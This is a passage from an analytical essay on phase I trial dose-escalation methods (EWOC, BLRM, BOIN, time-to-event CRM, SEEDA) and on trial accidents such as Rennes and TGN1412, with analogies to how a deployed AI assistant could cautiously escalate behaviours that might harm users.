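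Without the limit on step size, EWOC can raise the dose sharply from one patient to the next. With the flat prior and the alpha of 0.25 that Rogatko and colleagues used in their simulations, it would give the second OVI-117 patient about 970 mg/m², which is a quarter of the way up the range and more than seven times the first dose. The ban on escalating past a level where a third of patients had DLTs would also have blocked the escalation the CRM recommended in the 2008 trial, where both patients at a dose of 25 had one.

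The FDA imposed accelerated titration instead. This relative of the 3+3 rule treats one patient per level and doubles the dose until the first moderate side effect, then continues with groups of three and smaller steps. Rogatko, an inventor of EWOC, and colleagues responded by simulating nine scenarios, with 1,000 trials each. In every scenario, more patients received a dose within 15 percent of the true MTD under EWOC than under accelerated titration. EWOC also estimated the MTD with less error when it was in the middle or upper part of the range.

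The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that EWOC is safer. On average, 23 percent of patients in the accelerated titration trials had a DLT, while EWOC's target was 33 percent and its actual rate was usually slightly lower. Accelerated titration did much worse, with DLT rates near 50 percent, only when its starting dose was already the true MTD. In those scenarios, EWOC started at the bottom of the dose range. EWOC exceeded its target in some scenarios where toxicity rose more gradually than its model assumed. The simulations also counted grade 3 and 4 toxicities alike, so they cannot show whether a large early dose increase would injure someone more severely.

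A later trial combined the two approaches. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) describes an EWOC trial of the drug DZ-002, with doses from 0.8 to 15 mg/kg. The FDA allowed no dose to be more than double the last, and the clinical investigator limited each increase to 20 percent of the dose range. If the first patient has no more than mild side effects, EWOC alone would recommend much more than 1.6 mg/kg, but the doubling limit keeps the second patient at that dose. If the first patient has a moderate side effect, the second gets 1.2 mg/kg. The protocol still raises alpha by 0.05 at each new allocation, up to 0.5, regardless of the last result, which is the practice Wheeler had warned against. In the published example, though, a DLT at 1.6 mg/kg lowers the next dose to 1.0 mg/kg.

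Designers increasingly build such limits in from the start. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) lets a model recommend a dose, but forbids skipping dose levels, excludes unsafe doses and blocks incoherent increases. The regulatory climate has also changed, with the FDA issuing draft guidance on Bayesian methods in 2026. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes phase I trials as the most successful use of those methods so far.

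### The cap as a filter: Bayesian logistic regression

EWOC itself never became common. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review that found it in three of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006. Its cap spread further as part of the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), which comes from the paper that described the 2008 trial. The BLRM's curve has two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*:

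log odds of a DLT at dose *d* = log *a* + *b* log(*d* ÷ reference dose).

In the settings that *U-DESPE* (2025) uses for a comparison, the trial aims for a DLT rate between 20 and 33 percent. It may not use a dose if

Pr(DLT rate at *d* is above 33 percent | data) ≥ 0.25.

Since risk rises with dose, a dose has a DLT rate above 33 percent exactly when it is above the MTD for that target. The condition is therefore EWOC's cap in another form. But EWOC with continuous doses always chooses the dose at the cap, whereas the BLRM removes the forbidden doses from a fixed list and leaves a choice among the rest. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used the largest dose still permitted. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a trial of an antibody drug, applied the same 25 percent limit but also took into account laboratory results and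 drug levels in the blood.

Both methods still rely on a curve whose shape is chosen beforehand. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) keeps EWOC's cap but assumes only that toxicity never falls as the dose rises. In simulations with seven different curves, this model gave the smallest errors on four and the fewest DLTs and overdoses on four. However, the version Lee tested could never lower the dose, so if the current dose turned out to break the cap, patients would keep receiving it until the trial ran out of patients or more than four had had DLTs.

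### BOIN: a rule that fits on a card

Many clinicians disliked designs that needed a statistician to run a model after every group of patients. Berry (2026), in *Phase 1 Oncology Trials*, attributes the rise of the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) to this resistance. BOIN has no dose-risk curve. It checks the share of patients with a DLT at the current dose against two boundaries to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the dose.

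The boundaries come from three hypotheses about the true DLT rate at that dose. For a target of 30 percent, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) takes them to be 18, 30 and 42 percent. The lower boundary is the observed share that fits 18 and 30 percent equally well, and the upper boundary the share that fits 30 and 42 percent equally well:

log(0.82/0.70) ÷ log[(0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236

log(0.70/0.58) ÷ log[(0.42 × 0.70)/(0.30 × 0.58)] = 0.359.

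*Hybrid Non-informative and Informative Prior Model-assisted Designs for Mid-trial Dose Insertion* (2026) explains that these values minimise the probability of a wrong move under the three hypotheses. A separate safety rule permanently bars a dose once there is more than a 95 percent probability that its DLT rate is above the target. This rule protects patients far less than EWOC's cap does. The table gives the probability that the DLT rate is above the target for some common results, using only the patients at the current dose and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

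| DLTs at the current dose | BOIN's decision | Probability that the true rate is above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Go up | 24% |
| 1 of 6 | Go up | 33% |
| 1 of 3, or 2 of 6 | Stay | 65% |
| 2 of 3 | Go down | 92% |
| 3 of 3 | Go down and bar the dose | 99% |

A 25 percent cap based on the same evidence would rule out the current dose in every row but the top one, while BOIN would raise the dose after one DLT in six patients. It could even do so immediately after the DLT, if the trial had come back down to a dose where the first three patients were unharmed and one of the next three had a DLT. But BOIN would have lowered the dose after the two DLTs in the 2008 trial, because its decision doesn't depend on the sixteen harmless results at lower doses.

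### How many exposures one user would need

An assistant could apply the cap to a single behaviour, such as declining invitations on a user's behalf. Let *q* be the share of occasions on which this harms the user. If all values of *q* are equally likely at first and the user comes through *n* occasions unharmed, then

Pr(*q* > limit | data) = (1 − limit)^(*n*+1).

The cap is met when this probability is no more than 0.25.

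| Accepted harm rate | Harmless exposures needed | Time at five exposures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 6 days |
| 1% | 137 | 4 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,385 | 9 months |

A single harm raises the number of exposures from 27 to 52. The calculation also assumes that each harm becomes apparent before the next exposure and that the user's tolerance stays the same.

Applied strictly, the cap would forbid even the first exposure, because the probability that *q* is above 5 percent starts at 95 percent. Trials avoid this because animal studies suggest a starting dose, and EWOC's prior assumes that the risk at that dose is below the target. An assistant would need similar evidence, such as the user's answers to questions or experience with other people. A flat prior is pessimistic, since it gives even odds that the behaviour harms the user more than half the time. With a prior equivalent to 1,000 harmless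 exposures, the assistant would need only 385 more to meet the 0.1 percent limit, but counting those 1,000 as evidence about this user would need justification.

A more basic problem with rare and grave harms is that testing for them can cause them. If a user's true harm rate is exactly at the limit, the chance that they are harmed during the required run is about three in four, whichever row of the table applies. That may be tolerable if the harm is a badly worded refusal, but the system should never disclose a medical diagnosis to an employer to find out whether doing so is harmful. It should ask before each such action or not take it.

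Milder harms might give some warning of grave ones. The DZ-002 design slows dose escalation after moderate side effects, and in simulations this reduced the share of patients overdosed in eight of nine scenarios. An assistant could also become more cautious when a user reverses its actions. This helps only if small harms and grave ones share a cause. The DZ-002 model assumes a fixed relation between moderate and severe toxicity, but an assistant learns very little about the risk of disclosing a diagnosis from a user who never corrects its calendar entries.

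### Borrowing evidence from other users

Pooling data across users would shorten the wait. Trial designers have similarly modelled adults and children together so that doses for children could rise faster. But pooling can hide a group at higher risk, as a trial of the cancer drug naptumomab estafenatox shows. Tighiouart and Rogatko designed the trial for lung cancer with a target toxicity rate of 20 percent, and adjusted each dose for the patient's level of antibodies to the drug. An amendment then admitted patients with pancreatic and kidney cancer, but the dosing model did not distinguish between cancers. Six of the 39 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), or 15 percent, which was below the target. Four of those six were among the 11 kidney cancer patients, a rate of 36 percent, compared with two of the other 28 patients, or 7 percent.

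Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that the kidney cancer patients had been overdosed and the others underdosed. With so few patients, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. If the true DLT rate had been 20 percent, four or more DLTs in 11 patients would occur 16 percent of the time. But the overall figure would have hidden a real difference just as well.

The same thing can happen with users on a larger scale. If 1,385 people each go through one exposure unharmed, the 0.1 percent limit is met for the average user. But suppose one user in 2,000 is vulnerable, and the behaviour gravely harms these users every time and never harms anyone else. There is then an even chance that none of the 1,385 was vulnerable, and the average doesn't show the risk to a vulnerable user.

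Partial pooling is a compromise in which groups share information but are still treated separately. In *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026), each patient group has its own dose-risk curve and starts at the lowest dose. The method in *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials* bases the borrowing on how similar two populations' curves appear to be. A new user has no curve to compare, so an assistant would have to judge similarity from facts such as age or illness, which the user may not want to reveal. If the assistant does have these facts, it should lean towards separating users, because in Tighiouart and Rogatko's simulations with two patient groups, ignoring a real difference led to more overdoses, while allowing for a difference that did not exist did little damage.

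### Who should set alpha

In a trial, the investigators set alpha before the first patient, and regulators can object. The patients who might be overdosed seldom have a say, but doctors at least weigh both kinds of error on their behalf. A company that sells an assistant would tend to prefer a higher alpha than its users would, because excessive caution makes its product look less capable, while users suffer most of the harm when the assistant goes too far. At a company with a million users, an alpha of 0.25 could leave up to 250,000 of them with a setting beyond their limit, even if every probability were accurate.

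EWOC's loss function suggests asking users how many times worse it is for the assistant to go one step too far than to stop one step short. An answer of three gives an alpha of 0.25, and an answer of nineteen gives 0.05. The company could set a maximum alpha that an outside reviewer has approved, and each user could choose any value below it. Any later increase should follow a schedule fixed in advance and come only after harmless results. Wheeler warns that investigators who change alpha as they go may choose it to get the dose they already wanted, and a company eager to release a bolder assistant would face the same temptation.

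The question works only for harms that grow in proportion to the overstep, as they do in the loss function. Few people could say how many unnecessary confirmation requests are as bad as losing a job. For harms like losing a job, the user should decide which actions always need permission, and that decision should hold whatever the value of alpha.

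## The Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474: harm that came late and without warning

The dose-finding rules described so far, including overdose control, rely on harms that have already appeared. In January 2016 a healthy man died in a phase I trial in Rennes, France, after five daily doses of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474. Earlier volunteers had taken a single dose twice the size of his daily dose, or two-fifths of his daily dose every day for ten days, without serious harm. An expert committee concluded that the drug had probably built up in the brain until it suddenly became toxic. Closer review of what the drug was doing in earlier volunteers might have prevented the death, but a formula fitted to their side effects would not have, because none of those side effects were severe.

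### Ninety people on the drug, six of them at 50 mg

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. The Portuguese company Bial developed it, mainly for nerve pain, and hired the trial company Biotrial to test it. After the accident, the French medicines agency, ANSM, set up the committee that wrote *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016).

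| Part of the trial | Dose | People on the drug | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single doses | 0.25 to 100 mg | 48 | None |
| Test with and without food | 40 mg | 12 | None |
| Ten daily doses | 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg | 24 | None |
| Ten daily doses, stopped early | 50 mg | 6 | One death, four others ill |

The 50 mg course began on 6 January. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of the six volunteers on the drug went into hospital in a serious condition. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. Biotrial stopped the course later that day, and by 13 January all five were in hospital too. The first man died on 17 January. Two others still had trouble with memory and coordination when they left hospital, two recovered without apparent lasting effects, and one never had symptoms.

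The committee inferred that Biotrial had not at first thought the drug could be responsible, because it gave the sixth dose. But Biotrial's duty doctor had raised that possibility when referring the man to hospital, according to correspondence in the French press cited by Bird, Bailey and colleagues in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*.

### Why 50 mg a day was worse than 100 mg once

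A drug accumulates if people take the next dose before their bodies have cleared the last one. If half of it disappears every *h* hours, the amount in the body just after each daily dose levels off at

dose ÷ (1 − 2^(−24/*h*)).

In the volunteers who took 100 mg once, the half-life averaged about ten hours. At that half-life, the amount in the body after each daily 50 mg dose levels off at 62 mg, less than the single dose that six people had already tolerated. It levels off at 100 mg if the half-life is 24 hours, and at 171 mg if it is 48 hours. Bird and colleagues therefore argue that the 50 mg course would be hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be a day at most.

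The ten-hour figure was wrong for repeated doses. If it had held, drug levels would have stopped rising by about the third dose, but in some of the six volunteers they were still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth. High doses probably saturated the body's means of removing the drug, so exposure grew faster than the dose.

ANSM's committee reached its cumulative-dose explanation largely by ruling out others. Only one of the trial's fourteen groups had fallen ill. The capsules were pure, and a mistake in giving them was very unlikely. A shared genetic weakness was also unlikely, since the chance that all six carried an FAAH variant found in 38 percent of people is about 3 in 1,000. That left the total dose, which was 250 to 300 mg over five or six days, compared with a previous high of 200 mg over ten days. The committee wrote that the harm came "as if something gave way or swung suddenly"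 at a threshold.

BIA 10-2474 probably caused the injuries by acting on enzymes other than FAAH. A dose of 5 mg already blocked FAAH almost completely, so higher doses could have little further effect on it, but the extra drug could bind to other molecules in the brain. BIA 10-2474 was unusually prone to this. It blocked other tested enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block FAAH, while the ratio for a similar Pfizer drug was about 14,000. US and European regulators later also attributed the injuries to effects outside FAAH, and *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* notes that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar injuries. Nobody has established exactly what the drug bound to, or whether the threshold for harm depended on the total dose or on the concentration reached in the brain.

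### The safeguards that failed

Biotrial had doubled the daily dose at each step up to 20 mg, then multiplied it by 2.5 to reach 50 mg. The committee thought the steps should have shrunk as doses approached the range where harm was likely. But another doubling, to 40 mg, might not have been safe either. Volunteers would have been on the seventh day of a ten-day course when their total dose passed 250 mg.

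Biotrial also relied on out-of-date information when it chose the 50 mg dose. The latest blood results available came from the 10 mg group, two dose levels below. The first signs that the drug was building up disproportionately with repeated doses were in the 20 mg group, which had finished less than three weeks earlier.

More recent blood levels would not have shown whether anyone needed to take 50 mg at all. Animal studies had suggested that blocking FAAH completely in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but the volunteers' results put the dose near 5 mg. The committee called the planned maximum, 20 times that dose, excessive and said that Biotrial should have revised the plan.

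Although the drug acted on the brain, nobody tested the volunteers' memory, thinking or behaviour, either when selecting them or during the trial. Such tests might have detected early changes in the 50 mg group or in earlier groups, though there is no way to know.

The stopping rule was extremely permissive. It called for a halt if four volunteers in a group had severe reactions, and only six people in each group were taking the drug. If a dose severely harmed each person with probability *p*, the chance of reaching four would be

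15*p*⁴(1−*p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1−*p*) + *p*⁶.

That probability is 7 percent when *p* is 0.3 and only 34 percent when *p* is 0.5. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, the protocol required at least six cases before stopping, which meant everyone on the drug. On 10 January only one man was in hospital, so the rule did not require anyone to stop.

The committee nevertheless found that the trial had complied with the regulations and guidance then in force. It criticised a "supremacy of rules over common sense" and made six recommendations:

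1. Show that a drug is likely to work before giving it to volunteers.
2. If it acts on the brain, assess volunteers' thinking and behaviour before and during the trial.
3. Adjust later doses to the drug's measured effects in earlier volunteers as well as to its blood levels, and plan for extreme cases as well as the average.
4. Put safety before cost and convenience, for example by staggering repeated doses within a group and waiting for blood results from the group just below.
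5. Avoid multiplying the dose by a constant factor, or at least reduce the factor near the top.
6. Open an international debate on access to data from current and past first-in-human trials.

### Data that nobody outside could check

Bird and colleagues argued that the official investigations had neglected to compare the approved protocol with what Biotrial did. The protocol set no doses in advance for the ten-day courses, and 50 mg did not appear in it. Under the protocol, doses for the first four courses would depend on the "available" blood results from previous groups. The explicit permission to use blood results from two dose levels down applied to the single-dose part of the trial.

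The committee called for more open data but did not publish the blood results from the most important groups, or the dates when Biotrial received them. None of the investigators reported what the safety committee of Biotrial and Bial had looked at before it approved 50 mg. According to a press report, the man who died had told his partner that the team chose 50 mg over 40 mg because it expected too little effect at 40 mg.

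Eleven months after the death, Bial had still not published its Investigator's Brochure, which summarises a drug's earlier studies for those running a trial. ANSM's committee did see the brochure and found many errors. The brochure's chart of one test in mice left out an existing drug, gabapentin, which had reduced a pain score by 76 percent, compared with 41 percent for the highest dose of BIA 10-2474.

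Whether the harm came without warning is disputed. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day each had two short episodes of disturbed vision, which the safety committee judged unrelated to the drug. The ANSM committee called them double vision in its first report and blurred vision in its second. The difference matters because double vision was among the first symptoms of the man who died. *Le Figaro* reported that one of the two volunteers had also had a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial. The ANSM committee said that follow-up scans of the other volunteers had found nothing likely to be connected with the drug. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes unsteadiness and weakness in animals even below toxic doses, but the ANSM committee found nothing in the animal studies that should have prevented the drug from being tested in people.

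### TGN1412 and the value of waiting

An earlier accident had a simpler remedy. On 13 March 2006, eight men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates immune cells. Six received the antibody and two a placebo, in infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. At least five of the eight men had therefore had their infusions before anyone could have felt ill. All six men on the antibody became critically ill within 16 hours, but all survived.

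Sentinel dosing means treating one person first and waiting before treating the rest of the group. Often a second person gets a placebo at the same time so that nobody knows who has the drug. In London, all six men had muscle pain within 95 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first dose would have limited the injuries to one man. Staggering doses reduces the number of people at risk, but it doesn't protect the first person, as the researcher Noel Snell points out in *French study's death recalls 2006 UK clinical trial disaster (2016)*.

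Biotrial used a sentinel pair, with a 24-hour wait, only for the lowest single dose. In later groups it dosed volunteers ten minutes apart. A 24-hour wait in the 50 mg group would have achieved much less than it would have in London. If the man who died had been the sentinel, the others would have had four doses when he fell ill after his fifth. Stopping then would have limited them to 200 mg each, the total that the 20 mg group had tolerated over a longer period. But other volunteers fell ill later than he did, and one never fell ill, so a different sentinel might not have given warning in time. To be reliable, the sentinel would have had to finish the whole course and several days of follow-up before anyone else began.

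European regulators wrote their first guideline on such trials in 2007, after TGN1412, and revised it after Rennes. The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. The agency now expects sentinel dosing in every group, including those taking repeated doses, unless the company gives a scientific reason not to. Investigators must also review results from the next-lowest dose group before raising the dose, and consider smaller increases if exposure is growing faster than the dose.

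In healthy volunteers, dosing must now stop after one serious reaction that the drug might have caused, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. Under the formula's assumptions, when *p* is 0.3, a group of six has a 58 percent chance of reaching the threshold of two severe reactions, compared with 7 percent for the Rennes threshold. The single-reaction rule would have prevented the sixth doses on 11 January, but it might not have spared everyone, because Bird and colleagues report that a second volunteer already had symptoms on the fifth day.

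The guideline's advice on maximum exposure would probably have made more difference. Under it, companies should consider the level at which a drug fully blocks its target, since higher doses should bring no further benefit. In Rennes that level was around 5 mg, and a limit at that dose would have ruled out 50 mg before anyone was hurt. The guideline allows higher exposures if companies justify them scientifically, so the protection depends on how strictly regulators judge those justifications.

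### Counting patients who are still under observation

Slow harms are also a problem for the continual reassessment method (CRM), which depends on whether each patient had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Radiotherapy injuries can appear many months after treatment starts (Brock, 2023, *Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*), and waiting that long after every patient could make a trial impractically long. Cheung and Chappell (2000, *Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late-Onset Toxicities*) therefore proposed the time-to-event CRM, which lets new patients join while earlier ones are still under observation.

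A patient who has had a DLT counts in full. A patient who has not counts in part, with a weight *w* that is usually the time observed so far divided by the full observation window. The probability of a harmless result so far changes from 1 − risk to

1 − *w* × risk.

Take the seven-dose trial used earlier to illustrate the CRM, where the first patient took 5 mg and the target toxicity rate was 30 percent. If the observation window is 60 days, the first patient's progress has the following effect:

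| Days without a DLT | Weight | Mean of the CRM's α | Dose with estimated risk closest to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 25 mg |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 40 mg |
| 60 | 1 | 1.25 | 50 mg |

The partial weight only makes the model less confident until the first patient's observation is complete.

The time-to-event CRM would not have protected the volunteers in Rennes. When Biotrial chose 50 mg, everyone at the lower doses had finished treatment and nobody had had a severe reaction. With a ten-day window, every weight would have been 1, and the method would have been the same as an ordinary CRM with no toxicities in its data.

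Partial weights would have been misleading once the 50 mg course was under way. On the morning of 10 January, before the fifth dose, the six volunteers had completed four of their ten days, so each would have counted as 0.4 of a harmless result. If all severe reaction rates at 50 mg were considered equally likely at the outset, the probability that the rate was above 30 percent would have fallen from 70 to 39 percent over those four days. That drop is justified only if harm is equally likely at any time in the window. If harm appears only after enough of the drug has accumulated, four days without harm at the start are almost no evidence that the dose is safe.

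Statisticians can choose other weights. *Time-to-event continual reassessment method incorporating treatment cycle information* proposes updating the weights with data from successive treatment cycles. But until the first late injury occurs, statisticians cannot learn from those data that injuries come late.

### How long to watch a user

An assistant that learns from a user's reaction to each conversation is like the single-dose part of the Rennes trial. A user may benefit from every conversation and still, after months, find it harder to make decisions or work alone. No number of good conversations can rule this out, just as a harmless single dose of 100 mg did not show that 50 mg a day was safe.

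The observation window should depend on how fast such dependence builds up and fades. Suppose each day of use adds the same small amount, and half of what has built up disappears after 30 days without the assistant. After *t* days, dependence has reached

1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

of its eventual level. A three-week study, like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, would see 38 percent of the full effect, and it would take 100 days to see 90 percent. The figure of 30 days is only an illustration. A real figure would have to come from long-term use, since in Rennes the half-life from single doses was misleading. If dependence never fades, it never levels off either, and a window of any length could end too early.

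Ordinary use does not produce all the measurements needed to detect this harm. A company already records ratings and time spent with its assistant, but both may rise as a user becomes dependent. It would also have to test how well users do a familiar task unaided, and ask how often they make decisions alone or turn to other people. It would need the same measurements from before they started using the assistant, as the ANSM committee wanted for volunteers' thinking and behaviour. A planned break of several days would also help, because dependence may show only when the assistant is unavailable. These checks are intrusive, and users should be free to refuse them. If they do, the company should not treat the lack of bad results as evidence of safety.

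A company could also give a new setting to a small group of consenting users first, as a form of sentinel dosing. It would have to wait the whole window, in this example more than three months, before giving the setting to anyone else. The group would still have to be large enough to reveal uncommon harms. In Rennes, five of the six people on 50 mg fell ill, but if a setting makes one user in 100 dependent, the group needs 299 users to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who becomes dependent. The company would also need to check the worst outcomes, not only the average.

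An assistant has less reason to give partial credit for quiet weeks than a cancer trial does, because waiting in a cancer trial can delay treatment for seriously ill patients. The assistant can usually keep its milder setting until the window closes, with little loss to the user. It should also stay there if the stronger setting offers nothing more that the user wants. If a weekly reminder already gets a student to finish coursework on time, daily encouragement adds a risk of dependence for very little benefit. Like stopping near 5 mg in Rennes, this limit has the advantage of not depending on detecting harm first.

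## Sotorasib and the search for the best dose instead of the highest

Some volunteers in Rennes took ten times the dose that already blocked the drug's target almost completely. Cancer trials can also go past the useful dose, because most look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) rather than the dose that does patients the most good. The lung cancer drug sotorasib shows how hard this is to correct afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it at 960 mg a day, then required its manufacturer, Amgen, to compare that dose with a lower one. Fewer patients had severe side effects at 240 mg, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug worked as well. Some newer trial designs measure benefit from the start, though the evidence for the three described here comes from simulations.

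### Why a higher dose stops helping

The MTD made sense as a goal for chemotherapy, where toxicity suggested that the drug was working. A targeted drug blocks one particular molecule, and once it has blocked nearly all of it, more of the drug can add little. Statisticians often describe this with the curve

benefit = maximum benefit × dose ÷ (dose + *h*),

where *h* is the dose that gives half the maximum. A dose of 4*h* gives 80 percent of the maximum benefit. Doubling it gives 89 percent, and doubling it again gives 94 percent. Harm may keep rising, because the extra drug can act on other molecules, as it probably did in Rennes.

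Sotorasib blocks a mutant form of the protein KRAS found in about 13 percent of patients with the most common type of lung cancer. In May 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, a provisional approval that the manufacturer, Amgen, had to back up with further trials. According to the FDA's briefing document for its advisers (2023), tumours shrank in 36 percent of patients, compared with about 12 percent in the past for docetaxel, the usual chemotherapy. But the first trial had no comparison group. The Cancer Letter's *Data presented at ESMO strengthens concern that the labeled dose of sotorasib* (2022) reports that the FDA already doubted the 960 mg dose, because the drug's effect showed no relation to the dose. As a condition of approval, Amgen had to compare that dose with "a lower daily dose" in a randomised trial. After discussion with the FDA, Amgen chose 240 mg.

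### What the comparison found

Amgen's *Background Information for the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2023) gives the results for 209 patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment.

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank (response) | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
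| Severe side effects attributed to the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Severe side effects from any cause | 61.5% | 49.0% |
| Severe diarrhoea | 9.6% | 4.8% |

For every 100 patients, 960 mg produced about 8 more responses than 240 mg and 16 more cases of severe side effects attributed to the drug. The evidence for the extra harm is stronger. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in response runs from 4 percentage points in favour of 240 mg to 20 in favour of 960 mg, while the interval for severe side effects attributed to the drug runs from 4 to 28 points more at 960 mg. But doctors knew which dose each patient was taking, which could have influenced which side effects they attributed to the drug. For severe side effects from any cause, the interval runs from 1 point fewer at 960 mg to 26 points more.

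The death rate, however, was 25 percent lower at 960 mg, with a confidence interval from 47 percent lower to 7 percent higher. A conference abstract, *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, reported this as improved survival, and Amgen's *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* concluded that 960 mg had the better balance of benefit and risk. But in the full paper, *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say the study was too small for formal tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between response rates of 33 and 25 percent, Amgen would have needed about 500 patients on each dose.

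The trial therefore did not show that 960 mg is better, or that 240 mg is just as good. A patient who cared mainly about survival could reasonably choose the higher dose. The trial also did not test the effect of four times as much drug in the body, because Hochmair and colleagues found only 1.3 times as much in the blood at 960 mg. Exposure grew much more slowly than the dose, unlike in Rennes, where it grew faster. The similar results at the two doses may therefore partly reflect similar exposure rather than a fully blocked target.

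The FDA later refused to convert the provisional approval into a full one. Its reviewers had criticised a separate trial against docetaxel, in which many patients assigned to docetaxel dropped out early. CancerNetwork (2024) reports that the agency still accepted the dose comparison as fulfilling its requirement, and says this validated the 960 mg dose. That overstates the decision, because Amgen only had to compare the doses, not prove the higher one better. In colorectal cancer, where doctors combine sotorasib with another drug, CancerNetwork's *Sotorasib at 960 mg Plus Panitumumab Emerges as SOC* gives rates of severe drug-related side effects of 45.3 percent at 960 mg and 34.0 percent at 240 mg. The choice of sotorasib dose may matter less in future. Skoulidis (2026) explains in *Dr Skoulidis on Divarasib vs Sotorasib or Adagrasib in KRAS G12C–Mutated NSCLC* that a newer drug, divarasib,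 improved survival in a trial against sotorasib or a similar drug.

### Project Optimus

In 2021 the FDA also started Project Optimus, a programme to stop companies from taking the MTD into later cancer trials by default. The FDA's August 2024 guidance recommends that companies compare several doses before applying for approval, preferably in a randomised trial. The trial doesn't have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another or equally good. The FDA still recommended randomisation in 2026.

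By that standard, the sotorasib comparison might have been large enough, but it came too late. Regulators in dozens of countries had already approved 960 mg by the time Amgen had the results. An earlier comparison of the same size would have left the same uncertainty about survival, but nobody would have had to argue for changing a dose already in use.

### SEEDA: the most benefit within a limit on harm

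Phase I designs can also take benefit into account while they are still choosing doses. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, treat the trial as a bandit problem with a limit on toxicity. Their algorithm, SEEDA, works as follows:

1. Try every dose once.
2. Estimate the risk at each dose with a one-parameter curve like that of the continual reassessment method (CRM), in which a higher parameter means that every dose is safer.
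3. Add a margin to the parameter and rule out any dose whose estimated risk is still above the limit. The margin shrinks as results come in.
4. Give the next patients the remaining dose with the highest score, and repeat from step 2.

The score for a dose is

observed benefit rate + √(*c* log *t* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the trial has used that dose, *t* is the number of allocations so far and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for doses with few results, so the trial keeps exploring them.

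A variant, SEEDA-Plateau, assumes that benefit rises with dose and then levels off. It concentrates on the dose that currently looks best and its neighbours. At the end, it recommends either the dose where benefit seems to stop rising or the highest dose within the toxicity limit, whichever is lower.

In the main simulation, Shen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with six doses and a toxicity limit of 35 percent. The third dose was the best because higher doses were more toxic and had no more benefit. The last three columns show how often each design recommended each dose.

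| Dose | True toxicity | True benefit | SEEDA | SEEDA-Plateau | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 47% | 10% | 34% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 4% | 0% | 66% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CRM usually recommended the fifth dose because that dose's toxicity rate, 45 percent, is closer to the 35 percent target than the fourth dose's 20 percent. The method worked as designed, but patients would have had more toxicity with no added benefit.

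These simulations favor SEEDA because each trial had 300 groups of three patients, or 900 people, while real phase I trials usually have tens. SEEDA also protects individual patients poorly. It gave 17 percent of patients one of the two doses above the limit, and SEEDA-Plateau gave 16 percent, or about 143 people per trial. Both designs limit the average risk across all patients, so low doses for some can offset overdoses for others. With SEEDA's allocations, the average risk was only 20 percent.

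Because of the margin in step 3, SEEDA also counts uncertainty about a dose in the dose's favour, whereas escalation with overdose control (EWOC) counts it against the dose. Trying every dose at the outset is riskier still. In a second test, based on real data about benefit but simulated toxicity, the two highest doses had toxicity risks of 60 and 80 percent. Giving each to three patients would harm about four of the six on average.

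### SAFE-T: a separate dose for each group

Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, argue that trials cannot use SEEDA's opening step in practice. Their design, SAFE-T, gives the first few patients the lowest dose and chooses each later dose from the results so far. It also fits flexible curves for toxicity and benefit to each group of patients, such as men and women, to allow for differences in how they respond. The curves are linked, so results in one group inform estimates for the other.

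A group may receive only doses it has already tried or the next one up, and only if

estimated toxicity + margin × uncertainty ≤ limit,

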